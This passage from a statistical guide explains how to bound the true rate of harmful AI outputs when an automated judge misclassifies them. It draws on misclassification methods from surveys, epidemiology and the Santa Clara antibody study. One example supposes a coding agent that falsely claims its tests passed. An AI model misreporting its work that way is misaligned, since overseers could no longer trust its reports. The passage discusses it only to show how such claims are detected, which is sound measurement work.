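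We can find all such contradictions by working out which flag rates the limits allow. The flag rate is an average of fpr and sensitivity, weighted by the shares of benign and harmful outputs, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of their minimums or higher than the larger of their maximums. In the example, the limits allow any flag rate from 0.2% to 95%, and the set is empty outside that range.

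Chen and colleagues treat an empty set as a rejection of the assumed limits. To allow for sampling error, they calculate how far the observed rates would have to move for some harm rate to fit, and reject the limits only if that distance is too large to be due to chance. They suggest this test can detect judges that have stopped being informative on a new kind of data. A rejection doesn't show which limit failed. In the example, the judge may have become more careful about benign outputs, or a software fault may have erased most of its flags.

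Many failures never produce a contradiction. In the previous section's example, where an update raises the flag rate to 6%, the two-sided limits give a harm rate between 5.3% and 7.3%. When harm is rare, the check can detect a judge that flags too little but not one that flags too much, because the flag rate would have to exceed 95% to produce a contradiction.

At the other extreme, the limits may not rule out any harm rate. A harm rate of zero is possible only if q lies within the assumed range for fpr, since every flag would then be a false positive. A harm rate of 100% is possible only if q lies within the assumed range for sensitivity. If both are possible, so is every rate between them, because the judge might be flagging harmful and benign outputs at the same rate q. The limits allow every harm rate exactly when they allow such a judge, which is the uninformative judge from the first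 section. With only the upper limits α and β and a flag rate of 2%, that requires α to be at least 2% and β to be at least 98%.

### Molinari's direct misclassification approach

Molinari's 2008 article in the *Journal of Econometrics* gives a method called the direct misclassification approach, which covers all of these cases. The first step is to write the error rates as a matrix, with one column for each true label and one row for each label the judge might give.

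| | Truly benign | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1 − fpr | 1 − s |
| Judge flags | fpr | s |

Each column sums to 1 because the judge gives every output exactly one of two labels. Multiplying the matrix by the true shares, 1 − π and π, gives the shares that the judge passes and flags. The analyst then states which matrices are believable, for instance by using α and β to limit one entry in each column. A harm rate belongs to the identified set if at least one allowed matrix turns it into the observed flag rate. We find the whole set by repeating this test for every harm rate from 0 to 100%.

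The approach is useful because the restrictions can take almost any form, including ones that relate the two error rates. Mondal and Wang consider the assumption that false positives are no more likely than false negatives, which they find realistic for surveys about social programmes. Adding this assumption to the limits α = 1% and β = 20% raises the lower end only from 1.01% to 1.02%. The reverse assumption, that the judge misses harmful outputs no more often than it flags benign ones, lowers the upper end from 2.5% to 2%, but it is much harder to believe when harm is difficult to recognise.

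The matrix can also have more than two rows and columns. Molinari applied the method to types of pension plan in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people. For a judge, the labels could be benign, mild and severe. Suppose a judge labels 300 outputs mild and 100 severe, and never labels a benign output harmful or a harmful one benign. Suppose it also labels at most 10% of the mild cases severe and at most 20% of the severe cases mild. The number of severe outputs is then between 67 and 125. The calculation is the same as before, except that the population is the 400 harmful outputs and the "flag rate" is the 25% of them labeled severe.

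Each limit in the earlier subsections is a linear inequality when written in terms of the four cells of the two-by-two table. For example, a limit on the false positive rate means that F ≤ α(1 − π). Chen and colleagues use this to find the lowest and highest possible harm rates by linear programming, a standard way of maximising or minimising a quantity under such inequalities. Because the limits are linear, any weighted average of two tables that satisfy them also satisfies them, so every harm rate between two possible ones is also possible.

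Other restrictions lack this property, and the set can then split into separate pieces. Suppose a company used two versions of its judge and lost the record of which one labelled this batch. The older version wrongly flags 1.4% to 1.6% of benign outputs and has a sensitivity of 90% to 95%. The newer version wrongly flags 0.1% to 0.3% and has a sensitivity of 80% to 90%. The harm rate is between 0.43% and 0.68% if the older version labelled the batch, and between 1.90% and 2.38% if the newer one did. A harm rate of 1.2% is ruled out because it would require error rates that neither version could have.

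A gap can also appear when the data do not show which label means what. *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient* (2010) deals with independently repeated measurements whose error rates are unknown. The kappa coefficient measures how well the two sets of labels agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa restricts the error rates but does not determine them.

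Suppose we run the judge twice on the 20,000 outputs, it flags 2% each time, and kappa is 0.8. If the two runs have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, π(1 − π)(s − fpr)² must equal 0.8 × q(1 − q). Since s and fpr are between 0 and 1, the harm rate π must be between 1.61% and 2.49% or between 97.51% and 98.39%. The second range requires a judge that flags benign outputs more often than harmful ones. Kappa can't rule this out, because two runs of such a judge would agree just as well.

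Assuming the judge does better than chance removes the upper range. The independence assumption is harder to defend because repeated prompts to one model may share systematic errors, as Chen and colleagues warn.

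## Assuming that errors run in one direction

An analyst may know which way a judge errs without knowing how often. For example, a judge told to flag an output only if it can quote a dangerous passage may miss a lot of harm but rarely flag a harmless output. If all the judge's errors are of one kind, the harm rate lies on one side of the flag rate, and we need to assume a limit only on that kind of error.

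### Only misses, or only wrong flags

Suppose the judge never flags a benign output. Then F is zero, and the identity π = q − F + M becomes π = q + M. All 400 flags are correct, so at least 2% of the outputs are harmful. With no other assumption, all 19,600 unflagged outputs could be harmful too, so the interval runs from q to 1, or from 2% to 100%.

If total error is at most λ, misses can add at most λ to the flag rate:

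q ≤ π ≤ min(1, q + λ)

With λ = 1%, the harm rate is between 2% and 3%. If instead the judge misses at most a share β of harmful outputs, the flags make up at least 1 − β of all the harm, so

q ≤ π ≤ min(1, q/(1 − β))

With β = 20%, the harm rate is between 2% and 2.5%, which means 400 to 500 harmful outputs. Setting α to zero in the previous section's separate-limits interval gives the same range.

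If the judge never misses harm but may flag benign outputs, M is zero and π = q − F. All the harmful outputs are then among the 400 flagged ones, so the harm rate is between 0 and 2% even without another limit. If the total error rate is at most λ, the harm rate is between max(0, q − λ) and q, which is 1% to 2% in the example. If instead the false positive rate is at most α, the harm rate is between max(0, (q − α)/(1 − α)) and q, which is 1.01% to 2% when α is 1%.

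These intervals are all sharp, by the same tables we used in the proofs of the previous two sections. The table for each harm rate above q has misses but no wrong flags, and the table for each harm rate below q has wrong flags but no misses, so the errors in each table already run in one direction.

| Limit on the judge | Errors in both directions | Only misses | Only wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
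| None | 0 to 100% (100 points wide) | 2% to 100% (98) | 0 to 2% (2) |
| Total error at most 1% | 1% to 3% (2) | 2% to 3% (1) | 1% to 2% (1) |
| False positive rate at most 1%, false negative rate at most 20% | 1.01% to 2.5% (1.49) | 2% to 2.5% (0.5) | 1.01% to 2% (0.99) |

In each row, the one-directional intervals meet at the flag rate q and together make up the two-sided interval. Assuming a direction therefore keeps only the part of the two-sided interval on one side of q.

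How much of the interval this assumption removes depends on the kind of limit. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Measurement Error and Missing Data* (Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano, 2007) gives the two-sided widths when neither end reaches 0 or 1. The width is 2λ for a limit on total error, and λ/(1 − λ) when the same λ limits both the false positive and the false negative rate. Cutting at the flag rate q halves the total-error interval, but the other interval has a share q of its width above the flag rate and a share 1 − q below. With λ = 1% and q = 2%, that interval runs from 1.01% to 2.02%, and ruling out wrong flags leaves only 2% to 2.02%. Nearly all outputs are benign, so under equal limits on the two rates, nearly all the uncertainty comes from wrong flags.

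Knowing the direction of the errors also helps when comparing models. With a 1% limit on total error, the intervals for flag rates of 2% and 3% overlapped. If the judge never flags benign outputs, the intervals are 2% to 3% and 3% to 4%, so the second model's harm rate is at least as high as the first's.

### Fewer wrong flags than misses

We get the same interval under λ if we assume only that there are no more wrong flags than misses (F ≤ M), rather than no wrong flags at all. Then M − F is at least zero and at most F + M, which is at most λ, so the harm rate is again between q and q + λ. The interval is still sharp because a judge with no wrong flags also satisfies the weaker assumption. If the false negative rate is at most β, the interval is likewise q to q/(1 − β).

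In the example, the judge could make 50 wrong flags and 150 misses. The harm rate would then be 2.5%, inside the interval from 2% to 3%, even though 12.5% of the flags would be wrong. If there were as many wrong flags as misses, the harm rate would be exactly 2%, however many mistakes the judge made.

The weaker assumption, F ≤ M, holds exactly when π ≥ q, so making it means assuming the lower bound directly. The assumption is useful only if there is independent reason to think that misses outnumber wrong flags.

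An analyst who isn't sure of this assumption can relax it gradually. If wrong flags may outnumber misses by up to two to one, the lowest harm rate consistent with λ is q − λ/3, or 1.67%. If they may outnumber misses by up to three to one, it is q − λ/2, or 1.5%.

Misses and wrong flags have to be compared by count rather than by rate. In the invented table at the start, the judge's false negative rate was about 25 times its false positive rate, yet there were 160 wrong flags and only 60 misses. When 2% of outputs are harmful, there are 49 benign outputs for each harmful one, so the false negative rate has to be at least 49 times the false positive rate for there to be as many misses as wrong flags.

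For common harms the condition is much easier to meet. In the toxicity data of Chen and colleagues, where 65% of responses were toxic, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 4.5% of all responses and missed about 13.3%. Its errors ran in both directions, but the weaker assumption held. With GPT-4's total error of 17.8% as the limit, the assumption raises the lower end of the interval from 38.4% to 56.2% and leaves the upper end at 74.0%, so the interval still contains the true rate. If GPT-4 had the same error rates for toxic and non-toxic responses on traffic with 1.5% harm, it would wrongly flag about 12.7% of all outputs and miss only 0.3%, and the assumption would be badly wrong.

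### Equal error rates

When harm is rare, assuming that the judge errs at the same rate on harmful and benign outputs puts the harm rate below the flag rate. Someone with no view about the direction of errors might still make this assumption because it sounds neutral.

The assumption is the label-independent noise described under total error: if e is the common error rate, the harm rate is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). If q is below one half, this falls as e rises. With e at most λ, and λ also below one half, the harm rate therefore lies between

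max(0, (q − λ)/(1 − 2λ)) and q

For λ = 1%, the interval is 1.02% to 2%. At the lower end, about 204 outputs are harmful. The judge misses 2 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the 19,796 benign outputs.

Here the flag rate also limits the common error rate, e. If e were 3%, the judge would flag at least 3% of outputs even if none were harmful, so a flag rate of 2% means that e is at most 2%. Raising λ above 2% therefore leaves the interval at 0 to 2%.

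"Equally reliable" could also refer to the judge's own labels. In *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2011), Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano consider the case in which flagged and unflagged cases are equally likely to be wrong. If that error rate is at most λ, and both λ and the flag rate q are below one half, the harm rate lies between q and q + λ(1 − 2q). With λ = 1%, up to 4 of the 400 flags are wrong and up to 196 of the 19,600 unflagged outputs are harmful, so the flag rate now understates the harm.

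| What is equal | Harm rate when the error is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| Numbers of wrong flags and misses | 2% exactly |
| False positive and false negative rates | 1.02% to 2% |
| Shares of flagged and unflagged outputs with wrong labels | 2% to 2.96% |

A statement that a judge's errors are "balanced" can therefore put the harm rate below the flag rate, above it or exactly on it.

### When errors are plausibly one-sided, and how fast the bound fails

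*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* links one-directional errors to data that contain only positive labels, which are common in ecology and public health. If a naturalist records a bird species wherever she sees it, a record is good evidence that the species was there, but a missing record is weak evidence that it was absent.

A judge's flags resemble such records if each depends on evidence that someone can check. Suppose a coding agent claims that all tests passed, and a judge flags the claim only when the program's log shows a failed test. The judge will miss false claims that left no trace in the log, but its flags should nearly always be right. Setting a high threshold on a harm score also reduces false flags but increases misses. A judge that simply reads text and classifies it as harmful or harmless lacks these safeguards, so it can wrongly flag a novel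 about a poisoning or a lesson on computer security.

A judge that makes no wrong flags can still miss most of the harm. In the earlier example from Collot and colleagues, the true harm rate was five times the flag rate.

The opposite assumption, that the judge never misses harm, fits a broad filter that flags anything remotely suspicious. Such a filter usually flags a lot, and if it flags 15% of outputs, we learn only that the harm rate is at most 15%. A judge that flags just 2%, or 400 outputs, would have to be extremely good to miss nothing, because those 400 would have to include all the harm.

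Small departures from the assumption matter more for the lower bound than for the upper one. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* recommends softening constraints of this kind by a small allowance and varying it. For a judge that supposedly makes no wrong flags, the allowance can be a false positive rate:

| False positive rate allowed | Lower bound when q = 2% | Lower bound when q = 0.3% |
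|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.90% | 0.20% |
| 0.2% | 1.80% | 0.10% |
| 0.5% | 1.51% | 0 |

A false positive rate of 0.5% reduces the lower bound by about a quarter when the flag rate is 2%, and reduces it to zero when the flag rate is 0.3%. The lower flag rate corresponds to only 60 flags, fewer than the 100 or so that a judge with this false positive rate would produce in a batch of the same size with no harmful outputs. By contrast, if a judge assumed to miss nothing actually misses 0.5% of harmful outputs, the upper bound at a flag rate of 2% rises only to 2.01%.

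The flag rate alone cannot show that the errors run both ways, but other evidence can. If an expert finds that even one flagged item is harmless, the assumption that the judge never flags harmless items is false. Mondal and Wang point out another test for surveys. If a more accurate way of asking, such as an in-person interview instead of a telephone call, lowers the reported participation rate in a programme, some non-participants must have claimed to take part.

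Suppose we give the same 20,000 outputs to a more careful version of the judge, which we trust to miss no more harm than the original. If it flags 1.7% of them instead of 2%, at least one version must have flagged benign outputs. If it flags 2.3%, the result is consistent with the assumption, and the lower bound rises to 2.3%.

### Having experts confirm every flag

Experts can make the assumption nearly true by reading every flagged output and counting only those they confirm as harmful. Suppose they confirm 280 of the 400. The confirmed rate, 280 out of 20,000 or 1.4%, then replaces the flag rate in the formulas. With β = 20%, the harm rate is between 1.4% and 1.4%/0.8 = 1.75%, or 280 to 350 harmful outputs. Before the review, with α = 1% and the same β, the range was about 202 to 500.

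The review cannot remove the need for β, because the experts read none of the unflagged outputs. Without a limit on misses, the harm rate could still be as high as 99.4%.

β also has a different meaning after the review. A harmful output can now drop out of the count because the judge passed it or because the reviewers rejected it, so β has to cover both. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs and the reviewers confirm 95% of those, together they find only 76%. β must then be at least 24%, and the upper bound rises to 1.84%. To keep β at 20% with these reviewers, the judge itself could miss no more than about 15.8% of harmful outputs.

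A limit on the judge's total error gives a narrower range after experts review the flags. With λ = 1%, the judge may have made up to 200 mistakes. If the experts are right that 120 flags were wrong, at most 80 mistakes remain, all of them misses. The harm rate is then between 280 and 360 out of 20,000, or 1.4% to 1.8%, compared with 1% to 3% before the review.

Expert reviewers may also confirm some benign outputs, but only ones the judge has already wrongly flagged. If the judge wrongly flags 0.6% of benign outputs and the reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of those, the combined false positive rate is only 0.03%. In the example, if reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the benign outputs flagged and reject no harmful ones, about 274 of the 280 confirmed outputs are harmful. The lower bound would then fall only from 1.4% to 1.37%.

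Requiring two reviewers to agree would further lower the rate of wrong confirmations. It would also leave more harmful outputs unconfirmed, which would raise β. The rule would therefore make the lower bound safer but the upper bound looser.

### One-directional errors in surveys

Survey researchers have assumed that errors run in one direction when people hide or exaggerate something about themselves. Mondal and Wang give the example of food stamps, which some recipients conceal out of shame. They cite Nguimkeu, Denteh and Tchernis (2019), who found that few non-recipients falsely report receiving them. If no non-recipients do, the true participation rate is at least the reported rate. For education, Mondal and Wang allow for errors in the opposite direction, since people may be more inclined to claim a qualification they lack than to deny one they have.

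Nicoletti and colleagues applied a weaker assumption of this kind to poverty. They used the 2001 wave of the European Community Household Panel, with 103,605 people in ten countries, and counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. Some households misreported their incomes, and others left income questions unanswered. Missing answers affected from 7.3% of the sample in the Netherlands to 20.1% in Belgium.

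To bound the misreporting, they used a Norwegian study that had matched 1996 survey answers to administrative records. They set each limit about two standard errors above the relevant estimate, using the larger estimate where one limit had to cover two kinds of error.

| Error in poverty status | Norwegian estimate | Limit used |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong status, among all people | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Recorded as poor, among people who were not | 5.2% | 11.3% |
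| Recorded as not poor, among poor people | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Not poor, among people recorded as poor | 11.9% | 14.0% |
| Poor, among people recorded as not poor | 4.1% | 14.0% |

Following Molinari, they then assumed that poor people are more likely to appear above the poverty line than other people are to appear below it. They justified this by arguing that poverty carries a stigma. The Norwegian rates of 9.4% and 5.2% are consistent with the assumption.

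Although poor people were more likely than others to be recorded with the wrong status, the survey slightly overstated poverty. The Norwegian figures imply that it wrongly recorded about 3.7% of all people as poor and about 2.8% as not poor. An analyst who assumed that stigma leads people to underreport poverty, and so treated the recorded rate as a lower bound, would have been wrong.

The published intervals for four of the countries show how much the assumptions matter:

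| Country | Total-error limit only | Limits on error rates, with the directional assumption | All the assumptions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.4% to 19.9% | 0 to 13.6% | 7.4% to 13.6% |
| Netherlands | 3.4% to 21.0% | 0 to 14.2% | 8.7% to 14.2% |
| Greece | 10.7% to 29.9% | 8.1% to 23.5% | 14.7% to 23.5% |
| Portugal | 12.4% to 32.1% | 10.3% to 26.0% | 15.9% to 26.0% |

With all the assumptions together, the bounds range in width from 5.5 percentage points in the Netherlands to 10.1 in Portugal. Missing answers account for much of this width, including 5.0 of Denmark's 6.2 points.

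However, the upper ends in the last two columns do not match Nicoletti and colleagues' stated assumption. The survey recorded 10.1% of Danes with complete income data as poor, and 10.1% is also the upper end of the published interval for this group's true poverty rate. That upper end follows from the reverse assumption, that poor people are no more likely than others to be misclassified. Under the stated assumption, every mistake could be a missed poor person, so the upper end is 10.1%/(1 − 0.113), or about 11.4%.

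With this change, the upper end for Denmark rises from 13.6% to about 14.7%, and the interval widths under all the assumptions range from about 6.8 to 12.5 points. The published intervals put Denmark's poverty rate clearly below that of Greece, whose lower end is 14.7%, but the corrected upper end removes that gap.

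## Setting limits that can be defended

The intervals so far depend on assumed values for the limits α, β and λ. To defend a limit, an analyst usually needs a validation set, a collection of outputs labelled by both experts and the judge. The error rates observed on this set can be lower than the judge's true error rates, so they are not limits themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly flags one in 500 benign outputs would flag none in a sample of 300 more than half the time, giving an observed false positive rate of zero.

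### Exact limits from validation counts

A safer choice is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The exact version is the Clopper–Pearson limit. If the judge makes k errors on n labelled outputs, this limit is the error rate at which a judge would make k or fewer errors only 5% of the time. If the n outputs are a random sample of the right kind (benign outputs for α, harmful ones for β), the limit falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time.

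With no errors, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the judge wrongly flags none of 300 benign outputs, p is 0.99%, so α is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answer.

Suppose the judge also catches 88 of 100 harmful outputs and misses 12. A judge that misses 15% of harmful outputs would miss 12 or fewer out of 100 about a quarter of the time, and one that misses 20% would do so about 2.5% of the time. The probability is 5% at a miss rate of 18.7%, so that rate is β. The spreadsheet formula for β is BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k), which here is BETA.INV(0.95, 13, 88).

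With these limits and a flag rate of 2%, the harm rate is between 1.02% and 2.46%. We rounded the same limits up to an α of 1% and a β of 20% in the earlier sections. If we had used the observed error rates of 0 and 12% as limits, the interval would have been 2% to 2.27%, and its lower end would have assumed that all 400 flags are correct, based on only 300 labels.

Each limit can fail 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them fails may be as high as 10%. An analyst who wants 95% confidence in both can allow each a 2.5% chance of failure. Then α rises to 1.22% and β to 20.0%, and the interval becomes 0.79% to 2.50%. (All these figures still treat the flag rate as exact, although it has sampling error too.)

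### How many labels each limit needs

The lower end of the interval is above zero only if α is below the flag rate q. When the judge makes no wrong flags on the validation set, this requires (1 − q)^n to be below 5%, so the number of benign labels must exceed ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q. Each wrong flag raises the requirement:

| Flag rate | Benign labels needed with no wrong flags | With one | With two |
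|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These numbers are barely large enough to put the lower bound on the harm rate above zero. We need about twice as many to show that the harm rate is at least about half the flag rate.

The judge must also be accurate enough for testing to support a low limit. The judge in the invented table at the start wrongly flags 0.81% of benign outputs. Tested on 300 benign outputs, it would make no wrong flags only about 9% of the time. On 313, it would make two or fewer about half the time, so an analyst who stopped there would have about an even chance of showing that the model produced any harm at all.

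When a judge flags few outputs, having experts read the flagged ones takes less work than labeling thousands of benign outputs. A judge that flags 0.1% of the 20,000 outputs flags 20, and reading those 20 directly gives a lower bound on the harm rate.

The upper bound on the harm rate needs far fewer labels than the lower bound. Suppose the flag rate is 2%. If the judge catches all 10 of 10 harmful outputs, β is 25.9% and the harm rate is at most 2.70%. If it wrongly flags none of 10 benign outputs, α is also 25.9%, which is too high to give a useful lower bound.

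However, harmful outputs are much harder to find. With a harm rate of 1.5%, experts would have to read about 6,700 random outputs to collect 100 harmful ones. The analyst has to find them in a way that does not depend on whether the judge would flag them. If they are taken from the judge's own flags, the judge will seem to catch every one, because the outputs it missed never entered the sample. Harmful outputs found by another filter that misses similar cases will also make the judge seem to catch more than it does.

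### Accuracy on a balanced test set

Developers often test a judge on equal numbers of harmful and benign outputs and report one accuracy figure. On such a set, total error is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. An error of 5% therefore means the two rates add up to 10%, so either could be as high as 10%.

This 5% does not limit total error in traffic. Nearly all traffic is benign, so a judge whose mistakes on the test set were all wrong flags would wrongly flag about 10% of traffic, twice what λ = 5% allows.

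Using the judge's test-set error rate as λ can produce bounds that exclude the true harm rate. Suppose a judge makes 10 mistakes on 500 harmful and 500 benign outputs, an error rate of 1%. If it then flags 2% of 20,000 new outputs, λ = 1% puts their harm rate between 1% and 3%. But if all 10 mistakes were benign outputs wrongly flagged, the judge flags 2% of benign outputs, so it would flag about 400 of the 20,000 even if the true harm rate were zero.

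If a share h of the test set is harmful and the judge's overall error on it is e, the false positive rate can be as high as e/(1 − h) and the false negative rate as high as e/h. These maximums can serve as α and β when a developer has published only the overall error. For an error of 5% on a balanced set, both are 10%, and a flag rate of 2% gives an interval of 0 to 2.22%. The upper limit is still useful, but the lower limit of 0 is uninformative. Whoever ran the test has separate error counts for harmful and harmless items, which would usually give a better interval and also allow exact limits, unlike a percentage alone.

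### The right traffic and the right label

An exact limit accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the validation set and real traffic. The judge from an earlier section misses 5% of blatant cases and 60% of subtle ones. If 90% of the harmful outputs in the validation set are blatant, its measured miss rate will be about 10.5%, however large the set is. On traffic with equal numbers of blatant and subtle cases, it misses 32.5%. Adding more labels to the same validation set would only make the analyst more confident in a limit that is false for that traffic.

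An analyst can defend the false positive limit well by testing the judge on benign outputs drawn at random from the traffic. To defend the false negative limit, the analyst often has to argue that the harmful test examples are at least as hard to recognise as the harmful outputs in the traffic. Neither argument remains valid after the judge, its instructions or the traffic changes.

The limits must also hold against the true label, which can differ from an expert's label because experts make mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* works out the consequences of an imperfect reference for BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. In the final results of the study behind its emergency authorisation, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the infections found by PCR, the laboratory test used as the reference. But PCR misses infections too. The paper assumes that PCR catches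 90% of them and never gives a false positive. If BinaxNOW missed every infection that PCR missed, it caught 84.6% of that 90%, or about 76.1% of all infections, and missed the other 23.9%. The most favourable reading of the same data gives a miss rate of 20%, still well above 15.4%.

An AI judge can share blind spots with its experts in the same way. Suppose experts found 100 harmful outputs, of which the judge caught 88, but both the experts and the judge missed another 10. The judge would have caught only 88 of 110, so its miss rate would be 20% instead of 12%. If we assume that experts recognise at least 90% of harmful outputs and never call a benign one harmful, the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 90% of 81.3%, or 73.2%. That makes β 26.8% and raises the upper end of the interval from 2.46% to 2.73%.

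Expert mistakes can also make a judge look worse than it is. In one of the paper's examples, a new test and the reference agree on 90% of cases, half of all results are positive, and the reference's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the new test may be better than the reference. If the new test is more likely than not to repeat each of the reference's mistakes, the range shrinks to 80% to 90%. This assumption seems reasonable for two swabs from the same nostril, and perhaps for a judge that developers tuned to imitate the experts who now check it.

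An analyst can avoid the problem by defining harm as whatever the experts would call harmful. The interval then bounds the rate that the experts would report if they read everything. That may be all a company wants to know, but the interval doesn't account for harm that the experts overlook.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, a dispute about COVID-19 depended on the limit for false positives. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tested 3,330 residents for antibodies, a sign of past infection. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and took blood at three drive-through sites. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive.

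The team weighted the sample to match the county's sex, race and postcode distribution, which raised the positive rate to 2.8%, and then corrected for the test kit's errors. Their estimates ranged from 2.49% to 4.16%, depending on which data about the kit they used. These estimates implied that 48,000 to 81,000 people had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. Estimates from other outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%.

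The result depended on how often the kit gave a positive result for someone without antibodies. The manufacturer had tested it on 371 pre-pandemic blood samples, of which 369 were negative, and Stanford had tested it on 30 more, all negative. Two false positives in 401 is a rate of 0.5%, which would account for about 17 of the survey's 50 positive results. But the exact one-sided upper limit for 2 errors in 401 is 1.56%, which would produce about 52 false positives in a survey of this size. Setting α to that limit puts it above the survey's positive rate of 1.5%, so the lower end of the interval is zero.

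The highest published estimate, 4.16%, used only the Stanford samples, in which the kit gave no false positives. Zero false positives in 30 samples is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 9.5%.

Weighting cannot raise the lower bound above zero. If all 50 positive results were false, the weighted rate of 2.8% would also consist entirely of false positives, some of them in people with large weights.

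Bendavid and colleagues had warned that their range for the infection rate would include zero if the test's specificity were below 97.9%. Critics thought the data already allowed a rate of zero. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) estimated the infection rate and both error rates together from the survey's counts, and got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020) used a similar method and also found lower rates than Bendavid and colleagues had claimed.

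Two weeks after the first version, Bendavid and colleagues posted a revision with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. They had corrected the manufacturer's count to 368 of 371 and collected results from eleven more sets of samples. In all, the kit had made 16 false positives in 3,324 samples. The exact limit for these counts is about 0.73%, which would put the unweighted infection rate at 0.78% or more. This would settle the matter if one false positive rate applied to all the samples, but the individual results suggest otherwise:

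| Source of the blood | Samples | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in hospital before the pandemic | 1,102 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other sets | 1,310 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacturer's original set | 371 | 3 | 0.8% |
| Pregnant women | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| PCR-negative hospital patients in China | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Plasma donors in one set | 108 | 3 | 2.8% |
| PCR-negative samples, some with other respiratory viruses | 52 | 2 | 3.8% |
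| Patients with high rheumatoid factor | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |

At the pooled rate of 0.48%, a set of 1,102 samples would have no false positives only about 0.5% of the time. Four small sets with a total of 341 samples produced 11 of the 16 false positives, and each had a rate well above 1.5%. Some of the PCR-negative patients may have been infected, as noted in the revision, but this cannot explain the false positives among the plasma donors, who gave blood before the pandemic. If the residents of Santa Clara most resembled the plasma donors, false positives could explain every positive result in the survey.

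Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the error rates vary from one study to another. Their interval was 0.1% to 2.1% when they assumed modest variation and 0 to 16% when they allowed large variation. The upper end rose so far because only three studies had measured sensitivity. They also report that the statistician Will Fithian, without using Bayesian methods, reached the same basic conclusion that the survey cannot rule out a rate of zero once specificity is allowed to vary.

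The same difficulty arises when a judge has been right on thousands of outputs from several collections. A pooled limit describes the average of those collections, weighted by size, but the traffic may be more like the collection where the judge errs most often. Calculating a separate limit for each collection at least shows whether the limits differ enough for this to matter.

In their revision, Bendavid and colleagues replied that nobody could seriously believe in a rate of zero, since the county already had about 1,000 confirmed cases. Those cases do rule out zero, but 1,000 in a population of 1.9 million is a rate of only about 0.05%, which does not support a lower bound anywhere near 1.3%. They also argued that a rate of zero would require a kit with no false negatives. This is a mistake. If nobody has antibodies, there is nobody for the kit to miss, so the false negative rate does not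 affect the lower end of the interval.

The survey had better evidence that some of the infections were real. Of the 60 participants who had recently lost their sense of smell, 13 tested positive, whereas a false positive rate of 1.56% would produce about one. Most of those 13 had probably had COVID-19, unless the kit also reacted to another virus that causes this symptom. But they are only 0.4% of the sample, so they do not establish the original claim. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were compatible with both that claim and an infection rate near zero.

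### Limits from agreement between two runs

When there are no expert labels, an analyst may still have two sets of labels for the same outputs, either from two runs of the judge or from two human raters. Anne Kunz and her colleagues Thomas Augustin and Helmut Küchenhoff derive general bounds from the kappa coefficient (κ) in *Partially Identified Prevalence Estimation under Misclassification using the Kappa Coefficient*. The bounds need the same assumptions as the earlier kappa example: equal error rates, labels that are better than chance, and errors that are independent once we know whether an output is harmful. Then

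q/(q + (1 − q)/κ) ≤ π ≤ q/(q + κ(1 − q))

The harm rate is at the upper end of its range when the judge makes no wrong flags. Then fpr = 0 and sπ = q, so the earlier equation π(1 − π)(s − fpr)² = κq(1 − q) simplifies to (1 − π)s = κ(1 − q). The left side equals s − q, so the sensitivity s is q + κ(1 − q), and the harm rate π is q/[q + κ(1 − q)]. The harm rate is at the lower end when the judge misses nothing.

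Kappa therefore works like a pair of limits, with α = q(1 − κ) and β = (1 − q)(1 − κ). In the earlier example, the flag rate is 2% and kappa is 0.8, so α is 0.4% and β is 19.6%. The separate-limits formula then gives the same range, 1.61% to 2.49%.

Kunz and colleagues applied the method to tooth decay among Flemish schoolchildren. In three of the survey years, examiners re-examined between 120 and 157 children to measure agreement.

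| Year (age) | Children with observed decay | Kappa | Interval for the true rate | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 (6) | 11.8% | 0.577 | 7.2% to 18.8% | 5.7% to 21.9% |
| 1998 (8) | 28.0% | 0.602 | 19.0% to 39.3% | 17.0% to 41.6% |
| 2000 (10) | 38.0% | 0.746 | 31.4% to 45.1% | 29.7% to 46.8% |

Even a kappa of 0.746, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement, leaves a range of almost 14 percentage points. In each year, most of the final interval's width comes from the examiners' unknown error rates rather than sampling.

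An earlier analysis of the same re-examinations assumed that one senior examiner was always right and corrected the observed rates accordingly. Its estimate for 2000 was 30.6%, just below the kappa interval. The two analyses disagree because Kunz and colleagues treat the senior examiner as fallible, like the other raters. Neither assumption can be verified from the data alone.

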